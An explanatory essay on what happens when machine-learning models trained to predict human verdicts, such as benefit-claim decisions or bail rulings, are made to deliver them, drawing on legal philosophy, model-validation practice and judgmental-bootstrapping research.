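# When models trained to predict human verdicts are made to deliver them

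## What changes when a predictor of verdicts becomes the judge?

A verdict is a decision that settles a case, such as a court's ruling, an examiner's mark, a moderator's removal of a post, or a rater's choice between two chatbot answers. A verdict model is a machine-learning model trained on records of such decisions to predict what a person would decide in a new case. A lawyer might use one to estimate a client's chances in court, or an exam board might use one to find marks worth a second look. In both uses, a person still gives the verdict. But an institution can also stop asking the person and treat the model's prediction as the decision.

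A model that predicts verdicts outputs a guess about what an official will decide. When the model becomes the judge, the software may be identical, but the official no longer decides and the guess takes effect. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue that an organisation changes its policy when it brings a predictive model into its intake process, and that accuracy on old data is only partial evidence of how the new policy will work. They mostly have in mind models that advise officials, and the change of policy is larger when the model replaces the official.

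Suppose an office decides 10,000 claims a year for a disability allowance. An officer reads the application, telephones the claimant if something is unclear, sometimes asks a doctor for a report, writes a note on the file, and then grants or refuses the claim. The office trains a verdict model on its old files, and one January it lets the model decide instead. The model errs on 5% of claims, or 500 a year. It refuses 250 people who qualify for the allowance and grants it to 250 who do not. We can't tell from these figures alone whether the office made a mistake in January, since its officers may have erred more often.

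### Three verdicts on one claim

"Errs" could mean departing from the actual verdict, which an officer gives, or from the correct verdict, which the rules of the allowance require on the true facts of the claim. The model's output is a forecast of the actual verdict. The 5% in the example is the rate of departures from the correct verdict.

When officials make mistakes, their verdicts differ from the correct ones. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this with the scorer of a game in the chapter "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism" of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Once a game has an official scorer, the scorer's rulings are final and the players' own counts have no effect on the result, but the scorer still has a duty to apply the scoring rule. A drunk or careless scorer may record a run when the batsman never moved, and that run counts even though it is wrong. *Final But Not Infallible: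 Two Dimensions Of Judicial Decisions* (1998) makes the same point about courts. A defendant whom a judge wrongly finds guilty remains guilty as far as the institution is concerned until somebody invalidates the decision.

Databases record the verdicts people actually gave. Machine-learning practitioners often call these "ground truth", which makes it easy to forget that somebody chose them. *Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026), a paper on how people construct such data, gives the example of a well-known collection of mushroom descriptions, labelled "edible" or "poisonous" based on a field guide. Mushrooms of unknown edibility were labelled poisonous as a precaution, and the collection doesn't record which ones they were. A model could therefore match every label and still call a harmless mushroom poisonous.

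The gap can be wider still where the recorded quantity is a stand-in for something else. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents a diagram that separates the thing officials care about (such as medical need), the recorded stand-in that a model predicts (such as the cost of a patient's care), the human decision, and the model's output. In a verdict model, the recorded stand-in is the human decision. Some fields have a criterion, a measure of correctness that does not depend on the human verdict. For example, a court that releases a defendant before trial can later see whether the defendant came back. The claims office has little of this kind, apart from occasional medical examinations done for other reasons.

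A model's rate of agreement with the officers can vary while its accuracy stays the same. Suppose that the officers, too, got 5% of claims wrong. Every verdict is either a grant or a refusal, so officer and model disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. If the model's 500 mistakes fall on the same claims as the officers' 500, the two agree on all 10,000. If no mistakes overlap, they disagree on 1,000 and agreement drops to 90%. The model is right on 95% of claims in both cases. A developer who reports only the rate of agreement therefore hasn't shown how often the model is right, and a model that agrees with the officers on every claim has repeated all their mistakes.

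The three verdicts also help to locate a fault. *human in the counterfactual loop*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, observes that with a strong predictor, any failure of the system is either a failure of the predictor or one that would also have happened under human oversight. If an officer would have granted one of the 250 wrongly refused claims, the forecast was bad and better training data might help. If an officer would have refused it too, the forecast was accurate but the verdict was still wrong, and more data of the same kind will only make the model more confident in the wrong verdict.

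### Training, testing and deployment

The usual way to build a verdict model is supervised learning. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, an essay on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes the normal workflow as collecting and labeling data, training a system on it, and deploying the system. In the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) describe each training example as an instance paired with a label. For the office, the instance is a claimant's file and the label is "grant" or "refuse".

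Training adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, so that its outputs come closer to the labels. Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron of 1957, one of the earliest learning machines, sorted images into two classes using a weighted sum of their pixels. Whenever it misclassified an image, it shifted the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the answer less wrong. Modern systems are far larger but also learn through many small corrections.

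What training reduces is a loss, a number that sets the cost of each wrong answer. Write f for the model, X for a file and Y for its label. The quantity the office would like to keep low is the risk, the average loss over the whole population of claims:

R(f) = expected value of loss(f(X), Y)

Nobody can compute this, because nobody has the whole population. The office has n old files, and it can compute the average loss on those, which Hardt and Recht call the empirical risk:

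R_S(f) = (1/n) × sum of loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) over the n files

The generalization gap is the difference between a model's risk, or average error, on its training data and its expected risk on new cases. Both are measured against Y, which here is whatever the officer recorded. Neither includes the correct verdict, so a model with zero risk would reproduce the officers' verdicts exactly, even when they were wrong.

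A low average loss on the training files proves little, since the model has already adapted to them, so developers keep some files back. Suppose the office has 30,000 old files. It might train on 20,000, use 5,000 to choose between versions of the model (the validation data), and leave the last 5,000 alone until the end (the test data). Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) insist in *Model validation in machine learning* that only data not used in development should be called "test" data, because a score that guides a choice becomes part of the learning.

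They also stress that the held-out cases must be new in the same way that future cases will be new. In their example, a set of 600 short brain recordings from 30 people contains only 30 independent units if the model is to work on strangers, and a random split puts recordings from the same person on both sides. Repeating such a test gives a consistent score, but it doesn't measure how well the model works on strangers. The office could make the same mistake with claimants who renew every year. If Mrs A's 2023 claim is in the training files and her 2024 claim is in the test files, the score partly measures how well the model handles claimants it was trained on.

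### When new cases stop resembling old ones

Even a careful test relies on an assumption about future cases. Hardt and Recht give the standard version, which is that every case is drawn independently from the same distribution, meaning the same mix of files with the same relation between files and verdicts. They add that populations change over time and may depend on place and social context. When the cases a model is used on differ from those it was trained on, this is called a distribution shift.

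A model can make more errors when the mix of cases changes, even if its parameters and its accuracy on each type of case stay the same. Suppose the office's model errs on 3% of routine claims and 23% of complicated ones, and that a tenth of claims are complicated. Out of 10,000 claims, it makes 270 errors on the 9,000 routine ones and 230 on the 1,000 complicated ones, or 500 in total. If a factory then closes and the share of complicated claims doubles, the model makes 240 errors on 8,000 routine claims and 460 on 2,000 complicated ones, or 700 in total.

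A change in the relation between file and verdict causes errors in a different way. If parliament raises the income limit for the allowance, a file that called for a refusal last year may call for a grant this year. Officers would read the new rule and apply it, but the model keeps predicting what they would have done under the old one until somebody retrains it or alters it by hand.

Some shifts in the data have outside causes, such as factory closures and new statutes. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, distinguish such external shifts from internal ones, which are caused by decisions based on the model itself. The internal process is generally called performative prediction, meaning prediction that changes the data later used to test or retrain the model. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, illustrate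 it with a navigation app. The app finds the fastest road away from a concert, thousands of drivers take it, and the road jams, even though nobody tried to fool the app. In their notation, D(θ) is the distribution that appears once a model with parameters θ is in use. The parameters that were best for the old data are most likely no longer best for D(θ), and retraining on the new data produces a new model that can shift the distribution again.

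### The first day of January

Before a model takes over, an officer opens a file, telephones the claimant, learns that the form names the wrong employer, and records this in the note. Once the model takes over, the form goes straight to it and nobody telephones the claimant, so the note field is empty. Every file in the training data had something in that field.

Some of what the officer knew never reached the file. Guerdan and colleagues separate the recorded information that a model can use from context available only to the human, such as what a social worker learns over the phone. Court cases are a starker example. *Legal Fact Prediction* (2024) points out that the legal facts of a case, those the judge accepts as proven, usually become final only at judgment. A model that needs them as input therefore can't be used until a judge has done much of the work of deciding the case. Losing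 such inputs matters because the model's test score came from files that contained them, and some of them may have revealed the verdict, a fault known as label leakage.

The supply of human labels stops when the model takes over. A human label is a verdict recorded from a person and used to train or test a model, and the officers used to produce 10,000 of them a year by doing their jobs. The database will go on filling up with grants and refusals, but these now come from the model, so comparing the model with them will show 100% agreement whatever its error rate. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, notes that developers cannot calculate accuracy without labelled data. Watching for changes in the incoming files is not enough, because some shifts harm a model and others do not, as Nguyen, Shui and colleagues point out in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment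 without labels* (2025). Appeals will bring a few cases back to a human, but hardly ever a wrong grant, since the person who received the money has no reason to complain. Without new human labels, the office could go from 500 errors a year to 700 with no change in any figure it monitors.

People also adjust to the model. Kehrenberg and colleagues imagine a family that buys books after discovering that a model predicting students' success uses the number of books in the home. Claimants and their advisers can learn which phrases on the form tend to precede a grant, and some will use them whether or not they fit the claim. The officers who still hear appeals now see the model's answer before forming their own, and their verdicts may move towards it, an effect called deference. These reactions matter because the next version of the model will learn from claims and labels that the present version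 helped to shape.

A reward model, which is a verdict model that predicts human ratings, is in the same position. Developers use its scores to train another AI system, the policy. The policy's outputs change in response to those scores, and human raters never see most of those outputs.

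## Is a prediction of a verdict itself a verdict?

When the claims office uses its model to decide claims, it treats a forecast of an officer's decision as the decision. This looks harmless under one well-known theory of law, which holds that a statement of what the law requires is itself a forecast of what officials will do. If the theory is right, an accurate verdict model's forecasts are already statements of the law, and an officer has nothing to add.

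### The client's question

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes gave the theory its classic form in *The Path of the Law* (1897). People pay lawyers, he argues, because judges can call on the force of the state and people want to know when they are in danger from it. The lawyer's business is therefore prediction, and by "the law" Holmes means "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". On this account, a legal duty is a prediction that a court will make someone suffer for doing or omitting certain things. The duty to keep a contract, for example, is only a prediction that you will have to pay damages if you break it.

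Holmes recommends looking at the law as a "bad man" would, to keep legal questions apart from moral ones. This man doesn't care about his neighbours' ethical rules, but he wants to keep his money and stay out of jail, so he wants to know what the courts of Massachusetts are likely to do. Decent people often want to know the same thing. For example, a model that put a claim's chance of being granted at 80% would help the claimant decide whether to spend a week collecting medical papers.

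Later in the same work, Holmes complains that judges have failed to recognise their duty to weigh "considerations of social advantage". Predicting a verdict does not fulfil that duty. He also finds it revolting that a rule should persist through "blind imitation of the past" after the grounds for it have vanished. If officers applied an outdated rule throughout the old files, a model trained on those files will keep applying it.

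### The judge's question

H. L. A. Hart accepted that predictions have an important place in law, since a lawyer can often offer nothing better where the rules are unsettled. But he held that the prediction theory of law fits, at best, what private people and their advisers say about the law, and can't describe a court's own statement of a rule. In *Persistent Questions*, the opening chapter of *The Concept of Law*, he describes a judge who punishes an offender, taking the rule as a guide and the breach as the reason for the punishment. A spectator might see the rule only as a sign that judges are likely to punish, but that is irrelevant to what the judge is doing. John Finnis, another legal philosopher, quotes Hart's remark that a judge's statement that a rule is valid is "not a prophecy of but part of the reason for his decision".

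Set out in steps, the objection runs as follows:

1. Suppose that "What does the law require in this case?" means "How will the court rule?"
2. A judge who asks this about her own case is then asking how she herself will rule.
3. She will rule in line with whatever answer she reaches.
4. If she answers "grant", she grants, and her answer was right. If she answers "refuse", she refuses, and that answer was right too.
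5. A question that she can't answer wrongly gives her no help in choosing.
6. Judges do use the law to choose, and they sometimes get it wrong. So the supposition in step 1 is false, at least for judges.

Step 4 applies to the claims office as soon as its model takes over the decisions. A model that refused all 10,000 claims would predict its own verdicts perfectly, because each prediction would also be the verdict.

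The word "error" keeps its meaning only if the office still compares the model's output with the correct verdict, or with the verdict an officer would have given, and can find out what that verdict is.

Step 3 is the weakest step in the argument, because a judge might make a forecast and then depart from it. Felix Cohen, an American legal realist, followed Holmes in treating law as what officials do. According to a 2013 Jotwell review by the legal scholar Michael Green, Cohen's judge first identifies the law by predicting patterns of official conduct, and then decides on moral grounds how to respond to it. This is not circular, because the judge can predict a refusal and still grant the claim. But it depends on the judge making a decision after the forecast, and the office removed that second step when it put the model in charge.

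Green also separates two theories that critics of the realists often treat as one. Under the "decision theory", the law for a given set of facts is whatever judgment the court issues on them. Under the "prediction theory", the law consists of patterns in the behaviour of officials generally. The circularity argument is strongest against the decision theory. Someone who holds the prediction theory can reply that a judge got the law wrong, meaning that her ruling departed from the pattern. That reply works because she is one judge among many. If a single model decides every claim in the country, its outputs soon make up the whole pattern, and the two theories become equivalent.

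### Accepting a rule

Circularity may not have been Hart's main reason for rejecting the theory. According to Green (2014), in *Prediction Theories of Law and the Internal Point of View*, the fundamental reason was Hart's view that law can't exist unless officials take what he called the internal point of view.

Hart's "internal point of view" is the practical attitude of accepting a rule as a standard of conduct. The phrase is easy to misread as "the view from inside", but Shapiro points out in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006) that Holmes's bad man is an insider too. A man who accepts the rule that men bare their heads in church takes off his own hat, criticises men who keep theirs on, thinks such criticism fair, and uses words like "ought" and "wrong". People don't treat mere habits this way; Shapiro notes that hardly anyone reproaches himself for not having said "um" more often.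 An observer can count bare heads in church and forecast next Sunday's number without accepting the rule.

A verdict model is built from that kind of observation, since it is trained to match the recorded verdicts whatever lay behind them. Hart contrasts an adult chess player, who may move by instinct but would defend the move by citing the rules, with a baby who happens to push a piece onto the right square. The model gets the right answer far more often than the baby because officers who did accept the rules produced the files it was trained on. Hart makes a similar point about predicting what courts will do, which he compares to predicting that a chess player will move a bishop diagonally. We can make the chess prediction with confidence because we know that chess players accept the rule.

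Something without attitudes may still have a part in judging. Shapiro stresses that accepting a rule requires no belief in its moral worth, and that a judge may apply the law simply to collect a salary. Acceptance requires a commitment to behave in certain ways, and an office can show that commitment in how it runs a model. Its staff can check refusals against the rules of the allowance, say when one is wrong, and reverse it. Hart's condition applies to officials, so an office that works this way can meet it even if software makes most of the decisions. The office does not meet it if its staff answer every complaint by saying that the model has decided.

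Green notes that, on prediction theories, statements made from the internal point of view are morally suspect. In his Jotwell review, he recounts the realist Jerome Frank's view that judges who say a rule compels them are looking for a father figure to relieve them of responsibility. This criticism applies at least as well to an official who uses a model to avoid responsibility for a decision.

### Courts that do decide by prediction

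American federal courts regularly base binding verdicts on forecasts. When citizens of different states sue each other in federal court over state law, the judge has to apply that state's law, a duty that goes back to the Supreme Court's decision in *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938). The state's highest court has final authority over what that law is. If it has never ruled on the point, the federal judge has to predict how it would rule. Lawyers call this prediction an "Erie guess".

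A prediction can supply the whole content of a verdict. Suppose a federal judge must decide whether state law requires a landlord to warn visitors about a tenant's dog, and the state's highest court has never ruled on the question. She reads the state's statutes, the highest court's rulings on similar dangers, and the decisions of the state's lower courts. She concludes that the highest court would probably require a warning, so she rules against the landlord.

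This doesn't make the ruling circular, because the judge is predicting a different court. The state court may take up another dog case next year and hold that no warning is needed, which would show that her prediction was wrong. The judge also predicts to fulfill a duty she accepts, to apply state law. She gives her reasons in an opinion, and a higher federal court can review them.

Not every court can decide cases by predicting another court's ruling. Pomona College's course notes *Legal realism* consider the idea that a judge who asks what the law is wants to know how a higher court would rule, and point out that this leaves the highest court with no one to predict. The Erie guess likewise depends on another court that decides the question without guessing.

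Most states let a federal court send a question of state law to the state's highest court, which can answer it or decline. This procedure, called certification, takes time and adds to the state court's workload. But if the state court answers, the federal judge has its actual verdict and doesn't need to predict it.

The argument for certification is that an Erie guess deprives the state's highest court of a chance to develop its own law, since the case never reaches that court and it has no power to review a federal judgment. The next federal judge may then have little guidance except the previous guess. If the state court later disagrees with that guess, the landlord who lost will usually remain bound by the old judgment.

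The claims office has gone further than any federal court, because it predicts the verdict on every claim and no longer has officers decide any. It could restore something like certification by sending some claims to officers to decide as they did before, without seeing the model's answer, so that they could still contradict its predictions.

### Factors that ought not to count

A federal judge making an Erie guess tries to follow the state court's legal reasoning, but a verdict model can use anything in its input that helps predict the outcome. In Holmes's example, a lawyer describing a contract dispute leaves out that the client wore a white hat when he made the contract, because the court will act the same way whatever he wore. If judges were in fact harsher on men in white hats, a lawyer would have to warn the client, and an accurate model would have to take hats into account. But a judge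 who noticed the pattern would have to stop treating those men more harshly.

A model can even make such a pattern worse. Suppose the office has a group of borderline claims, alike in every relevant way, and officers read half in the morning and half in the afternoon. They grant 60% of the morning claims and 40% of the afternoon ones. A forecaster who predicts "grant" for every morning claim and "refuse" for every afternoon claim will be right 60% of the time, while one who ignores the time of day can do no better than 50%. If the office turns the more accurate forecasts into verdicts, the gap between morning and afternoon grant rates grows from 20 percentage points to 100, even though the claims are alike.

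Pasquale and Cashwell (2018), in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*, found a similar danger in a model that used counts of short word sequences to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. Its developers reported an average accuracy of 79%. For cases about private and family life, the most predictive group of words included "son", "result" and "russian". Pasquale and Cashwell warn that a court using such a model to decide which cases to hear first might put sons ahead of daughters or Russians ahead of Poles. They call this a clear legal mistake, since each person has a right to a hearing on the merits of their case.

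### Reasons

Pasquale and Cashwell's larger complaint is that prediction displaces persuasion. A lawyer who argues a point gives the judge a reason to accept or reject. But they think much predictive research treats the judge like a storm cloud, whose path a forecaster can extrapolate from thousands of earlier clouds without understanding the weather. A lawyer who relies on such research may look for phrases that tended to come before a win, whether or not they bear on the merits. Pasquale and Cashwell doubt that using those phrases would be ethical if they influence the judge in a way the judge can't detect.

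Defenders of automated decisions reply that people are opaque too. Pasquale and Cashwell quote Christine Remington, an assistant attorney general in Wisconsin, who said the judge's head is "a black box, too". The realists had already made a similar argument when they dismissed many judges' stated reasons as cover for the real ones. Pasquale and Cashwell answer that judges must explain important decisions, and that people can question them and rebuke them for discriminating.

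Their answer holds even if the realists were partly right about judges' motives. If an officer's letter refuses a claim because the household earns £21,000 a year, the claimant can send in a payslip showing £12,000. The officer must then change the decision or find another reason, which the claimant can also challenge. If the letter gave only a score of 0.31, the claimant would have nothing to correct.

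Another part of their criticism is out of date. They were writing about a model that ignored grammar and word order, but language models now write complete opinions with reasons, and the office could attach one to every refusal. These count as reasons only if they are connected to the outcome, which the office can test by correcting the income figure in the file and running the claim again. If the model still refuses and only writes a new explanation, the claimant was disputing an opinion that didn't determine the refusal.

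### The case for prediction

D'Amato takes a more favorable view of the predictive theory in *Legal Realism Explains Nothing*, arguing that later lawyers misinterpreted Holmes and that a closer study of law as prediction might reduce the lawmaking by judges that realism left behind. The idea appeals to anyone who has to deal with the claims office, because an officer who follows the office's predictable practice has less room for private theories about who deserves an allowance. A model trained on the office's settled practice leaves even less room for such theories, and it might also make fewer mistakes than the officers and answer in a day.

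Pasquale and Cashwell report that the developers of the human rights model proposed a more modest use for it, as an aid for lawyers and judges. The court could use it to prioritize applications that probably involved a violation, and shorter delays might encourage people to apply who would otherwise have given up. The judges would still give the verdict, though the model would influence whose case they reached first.

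These arguments are strongest where the rules settle the case. Hart's example of a case they don't settle involves a ban on vehicles in a park. The ban plainly covers cars and buses, but those who made it may never have thought of a child's electric toy car. If so, they haven't decided whether the park's quiet matters more than the child's fun, and somebody has to. If a model trained on earlier cases makes the decision, the answer will depend on which of those cases the toy car resembles, and nobody will have weighed quiet against fun. D'Amato hoped for less lawmaking, but the model's decision would still make new law, and nobody would take responsibility for it.

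Morison and Harkens (2019) regard the legal process as essentially social, so they doubt that algorithms can ever fully reproduce judging. They also think that having software do part of the work while keeping a human judge doesn't avoid the problems of full automation, because the algorithm's way of framing a case still enters the judge's work.

### Authority

A verdict also needs authority. In Hart's example of a game with an official scorer, the players still keep their own count. Hart holds that they are applying the scoring rule, as the scorer does, rather than predicting what the scorer will say. But only the scorer's count is final, even if a player counts more accurately.

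By the same reasoning, a model's output becomes a verdict only when a rule with the necessary force makes it final, however accurate the output is. Parliament could pass such a rule for the disability allowance, and two companies could agree to one in a contract that sends their disputes to an automated arbitrator. Green's review points out that authority can reach further in a court than in a game. An umpire's call settles one play, while an American judge's reading of the law often binds other officials in later cases. If an institution gives a model this wider authority, one bad reading can govern many people who had no part in the original dispute.

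A final output can still be wrong under the rules of the allowance, as a scorer's ruling can be under the rules of a game. Hart contrasts ordinary games with "scorer's discretion", a game whose only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says. In that game the scorer can't make a mistake, and the players' own counts can only be predictions. Cricket could turn into it without anyone announcing a change, if the scorer ignored cricket's scoring rule often enough and the players put up with it. The office could change in the same way. Its staff might at first treat the model's refusals as final but open to criticism under the rules. Some years later, when nobody who has decided a claim by hand still works there, they might tell a claimant that she doesn't qualify because her score is below 0.5. The score would then have become the rule, and nobody in the office could say that the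 model had refused her wrongly.

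## Can a model of a judge decide better than the judge?

Even if the claims office trains its model only on officers' verdicts, the model can be right more often than the officers, because people don't apply their own standards evenly. An officer might grant a claim on a quiet Tuesday and refuse an almost identical one on Friday, after a bad night and forty other files. A model fitted to her verdicts captures how she usually weighs a file and leaves out much of this day-to-day variation. This is the best argument for letting the model decide, and psychologists have been testing it since the 1960s.

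### Fitting a model to one person

Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, reviews the method and traces its name to the idea that forecasters can lift themselves by their own bootstraps. A person first judges a set of cases, each described by a few numbers, which psychologists call cues. Without using the true outcomes, a statistician then finds the weighted sum of the cues that comes closest to the person's judgments, and uses that sum to judge new cases.

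Suppose an officer rates 200 claims from 1 to 10, and each file gives the claimant's income, working hours and score on a medical form. A weighted sum fitted to her ratings might lower the rating by 0.4 for every extra £1,000 of income and raise it by 0.5 for every point on the medical form. The officer may never have thought in such terms, but the sum, unlike her, gives the same file the same rating every time.

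Using a model of the judge also saves time. Armstrong describes a hospital where twelve physicians spent a total of about 64 working days choosing interns from 200 applicants. With a model of their choices, a clerk could have entered the data in less than a day.

### Twenty-nine psychologists and their models

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, worked out when a model will be more accurate than the person it copies. He used 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, the MMPI, for each of 861 psychiatric patients at seven hospitals and clinics. Every patient had been diagnosed as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists saw only the scores and rated each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Many clinicians believed that reading the scores correctly depended on complicated patterns among them, which a weighted sum can't represent,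 so the task seemed hard for the models.

Goldberg measured accuracy by validity, the correlation between a set of ratings and the actual diagnoses. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no such relation. An equation from earlier work on judgment splits a judge's validity into parts:

Judge's validity = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

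- Re is the correlation between the diagnoses and the weighted sum of scores that fits them best. It measures how well any such sum can predict the diagnoses.
- Rs is the correlation between the psychologist's ratings and the weighted sum that fits those ratings best. It would be 1 if she always used the same fixed weights.
- G is the correlation between those two weighted sums. It is high if her usual weights do much the same work as the best ones.
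- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is above zero if she tends to depart from her usual weights in ways that bring her closer to the diagnoses.

A model of the psychologist is itself a weighted sum, so its Rs is 1 and the second half of the equation disappears:

Model's validity = G × Re

For the typical psychologist, G was .68, Re was .46, Rs was .77 and C was .08. The model's validity is therefore .68 × .46, or about .31. The psychologist's validity is the sum of the equation's two terms, .31 × .77 (about .24) and .08 × .89 × .64 (about .05). With these rounded figures it comes to about .29, and Goldberg reports .28.

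By replacing the psychologist with her model, the office would recover about .07 that she lost by using her weights unevenly and give up about .05 that she gained from worthwhile departures from them. With the other figures unchanged, she would have matched her model if C had been about .13. Rs also falls below 1 when a judge consistently follows a pattern that no weighted sum can express, so not all of the difference is due to carelessness.

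Across the full set of patients, 86% of the models were more accurate than the psychologists whose judgments they were trained to predict. When Goldberg instead fitted each model to a seventh of the profiles and tested it on the rest, 79% were still more accurate than their psychologists, and 72% were when he fitted them to only a tenth. The improvement was small, though, and neither the typical psychologist nor the typical model predicted the diagnosis well.

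Modelling brought no improvement when Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists. The average had a validity of .35, and a model of the average had .33. Averaging had already cancelled most of the individual inconsistency, so the model had little left to remove. An office worried about inconsistency could therefore have several officers decide each claim, but using three per claim would mean making 30,000 decisions a year for its 10,000 claims.

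### How much of the judge is in the model?

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks and 1,110 models of individual judges. The models outperformed the judges in 42 of the tasks and raised validity by .07 on average. The gain was .12 over novices, who were mostly students, and .03 over experts, where the margin of error included zero. An institution that wants to replace experienced officials should expect a gain closer to .03.

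These gains don't seem to come from capturing the judge's expertise and removing the inconsistency. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes describes how he and a colleague built models with random weights, fixing in advance only whether each cue should count for or against. On Goldberg's patients, 10,000 such models had an average validity of .30, against .31 for the models of the psychologists. Putting the cues on a common scale and weighting them equally produced .34. When students predicted other students' grades, their own predictions had a validity of .33, while models of their judgments reached .50, the random models .51 and equal weights .60.

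So in these tasks, most of the benefit came from consistently using sensible cues in the right direction. The judge's particular weights added little. The claims office might do as well with a short published points system as with a model trained on thousands of old verdicts, and a claimant could check the points herself.

Such a system still needs people to choose the cues and read them off each case. Dawes describes a study in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each biopsy, and then rated its overall severity. The overall ratings had practically no relation to how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that combined the features the same doctors had recorded did predict survival.

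The office in the example removed both parts of the officer's job in January. It could have had officers continue to telephone claimants and record the facts, and used a model only to combine what they found. Bootstrapping research supports that arrangement better than it supports giving the model only the form.

### The predicted judge

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) applied the same idea to real bail decisions in New York City. Soon after an arrest there, a judge decides whether the defendant will await trial at home or in jail. Under state law, the judge is supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court. The data covered 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013.

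One model was trained on what defendants did after release and another on what judges decided. The second, called the predicted judge, estimates the probability that a judge would release someone with a given criminal record, current charge and so on. It uses no information about who came back to court. It combines many small decision trees, so it can represent patterns that a weighted sum would miss.

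A fair comparison has to deal with selective labels, since nobody sees whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. The researchers sorted judges into five groups by leniency. Cases were assigned more or less by chance, so the groups saw similar defendants. The researchers started with the defendants released by the most lenient judges, because their behaviour after release was on record. Each model then picked more people to jail from among these defendants, and the researchers compared the results with those of the stricter judges.

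The second-most-lenient group detained 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient group, and missed court appearances (which the researchers call "crime" in the New York data) were 9.9% lower.

| Who chooses the extra people to jail | Extra detention needed for a 9.9% cut | Cut achieved with 6.6 points of extra detention |
|---|---|---|
| The judges | 6.6 points | 9.9% |
| The predicted judge | 4.7 points | 13.4% |
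| The model trained on defendants' behaviour | 2.8 points | 20.1% |

For the same reduction in missed appearances, the judges jailed 66 more of every 1,000 defendants, while the predicted judge would have jailed 47 more. That difference of 19 people is half what the model trained on behaviour would have achieved. If both models instead jailed 66 more, the predicted judge would get only about a third of the other model's additional reduction in missed appearances.

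Part of this gain could come from averaging, as Goldberg found with his psychologists, because the predicted judge learned from many judges at once. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore built separate models of seven judges with very large caseloads. Each model also did better than the stricter groups' actual decisions. This doesn't quite show that each model would do better than its own judge, but it makes averaging an unlikely explanation for the whole gain. The predicted judge also did better than the real judges in records of 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties.

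Kleinberg and colleagues found that decisions improved when a model's predictions of what judges would decide replaced the judges' own decisions. They conclude that the influences missing from the records, such as the judge's mood or the defendant's appearance, mostly added noise. Economists often assume instead that when a judge departs from what her records predict, she knows something the records leave out. Judges do see more than the model does, including how the defendant behaves in court, but if they had used this extra information well, removing it should have made the decisions worse.

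### Noise and bias

Noise is variation in verdicts that is unrelated to the merits of the cases. Bias is consistent error in one direction. Bootstrapping reduces noise, but it preserves bias and can even make it worse.

Suppose 1,000 claims are alike in every relevant way, and officers grant 700 and refuse 300 depending on how they feel that day. A model that gives each claim its most likely verdict will grant all 1,000. The training files look the same whether the rules call for granting or refusing these claims. If granting is correct, the model avoids the officers' 300 mistakes, but if refusing is correct, it makes 1,000 mistakes where the officers made 700.

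The model must also have no information about whatever causes the noise. Otherwise it can learn the pattern, as with the office's morning and afternoon claims.

Shared mistakes appeared in some of the earliest work on the subject. In a 1917 study that Armstrong recounts, experts rated 500 ears of corn to predict the coming crop. They largely agreed with one another, and a model of a typical expert closely matched their ratings. The model was useful for showing that the experts paid too much attention to the length of the ear. It would have been much less useful for choosing corn, because its ratings were only weakly related to the actual yield.

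In the 11 comparisons in Armstrong's review, the models were more accurate than the judges in eight and equally accurate in two. They were less accurate in one, from the Israeli military, where interviewers had rated 26,197 conscripts on their chance of success. The interviewers' ratings correlated at .230 with later disciplinary records, and the models' ratings at .216. Interviewers had favoured independent-minded recruits, though independence has no obvious link to staying out of disciplinary trouble, and the models applied this preference in every case.

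Inconsistency can even protect people from a bad standard. Armstrong cites experiments in which academic reviewers were biased against papers with surprising findings, and remarks that researchers with such findings should hope the reviewing is unreliable, so that one of their papers is eventually accepted. Similarly, a claimant whom most officers would wrongly refuse can apply again and may get a different officer, but a fixed model that has refused her file once will refuse it again.

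### Judges who know something the model doesn't

The New York result is an average across judges, so a few may still use their extra information well. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, looked for such judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. Bail judges there see a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain, and they may override the recommendation. The score predicts misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest), not the judge's decision.

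A judge who releases fewer people will usually see less misconduct, so the researchers compared each of 62 judges with how the algorithm would have done at the same release rate. They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random, although that estimate has a standard error of 14 percentage points.

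The other 10% did better than the algorithm. Luck doesn't seem to explain the differences between judges, since those who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half.

Angelova and colleagues then built separate models of the decisions of the more and the less skilled judges. The two models produced nearly the same misconduct rates, slightly higher than the algorithm's. The less skilled judges did worse than their model, as Goldberg would have expected, while the more skilled judges did better than theirs. Both groups treated the recorded facts in much the same way, so the researchers think the groups differed in how they used information outside the algorithm's input.

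Some of the less skilled judges' problems were easy to see. After they held a hearing for a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The skilled judges' rate showed no clear change. In a survey, the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the skilled judges gave more to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford to pay.

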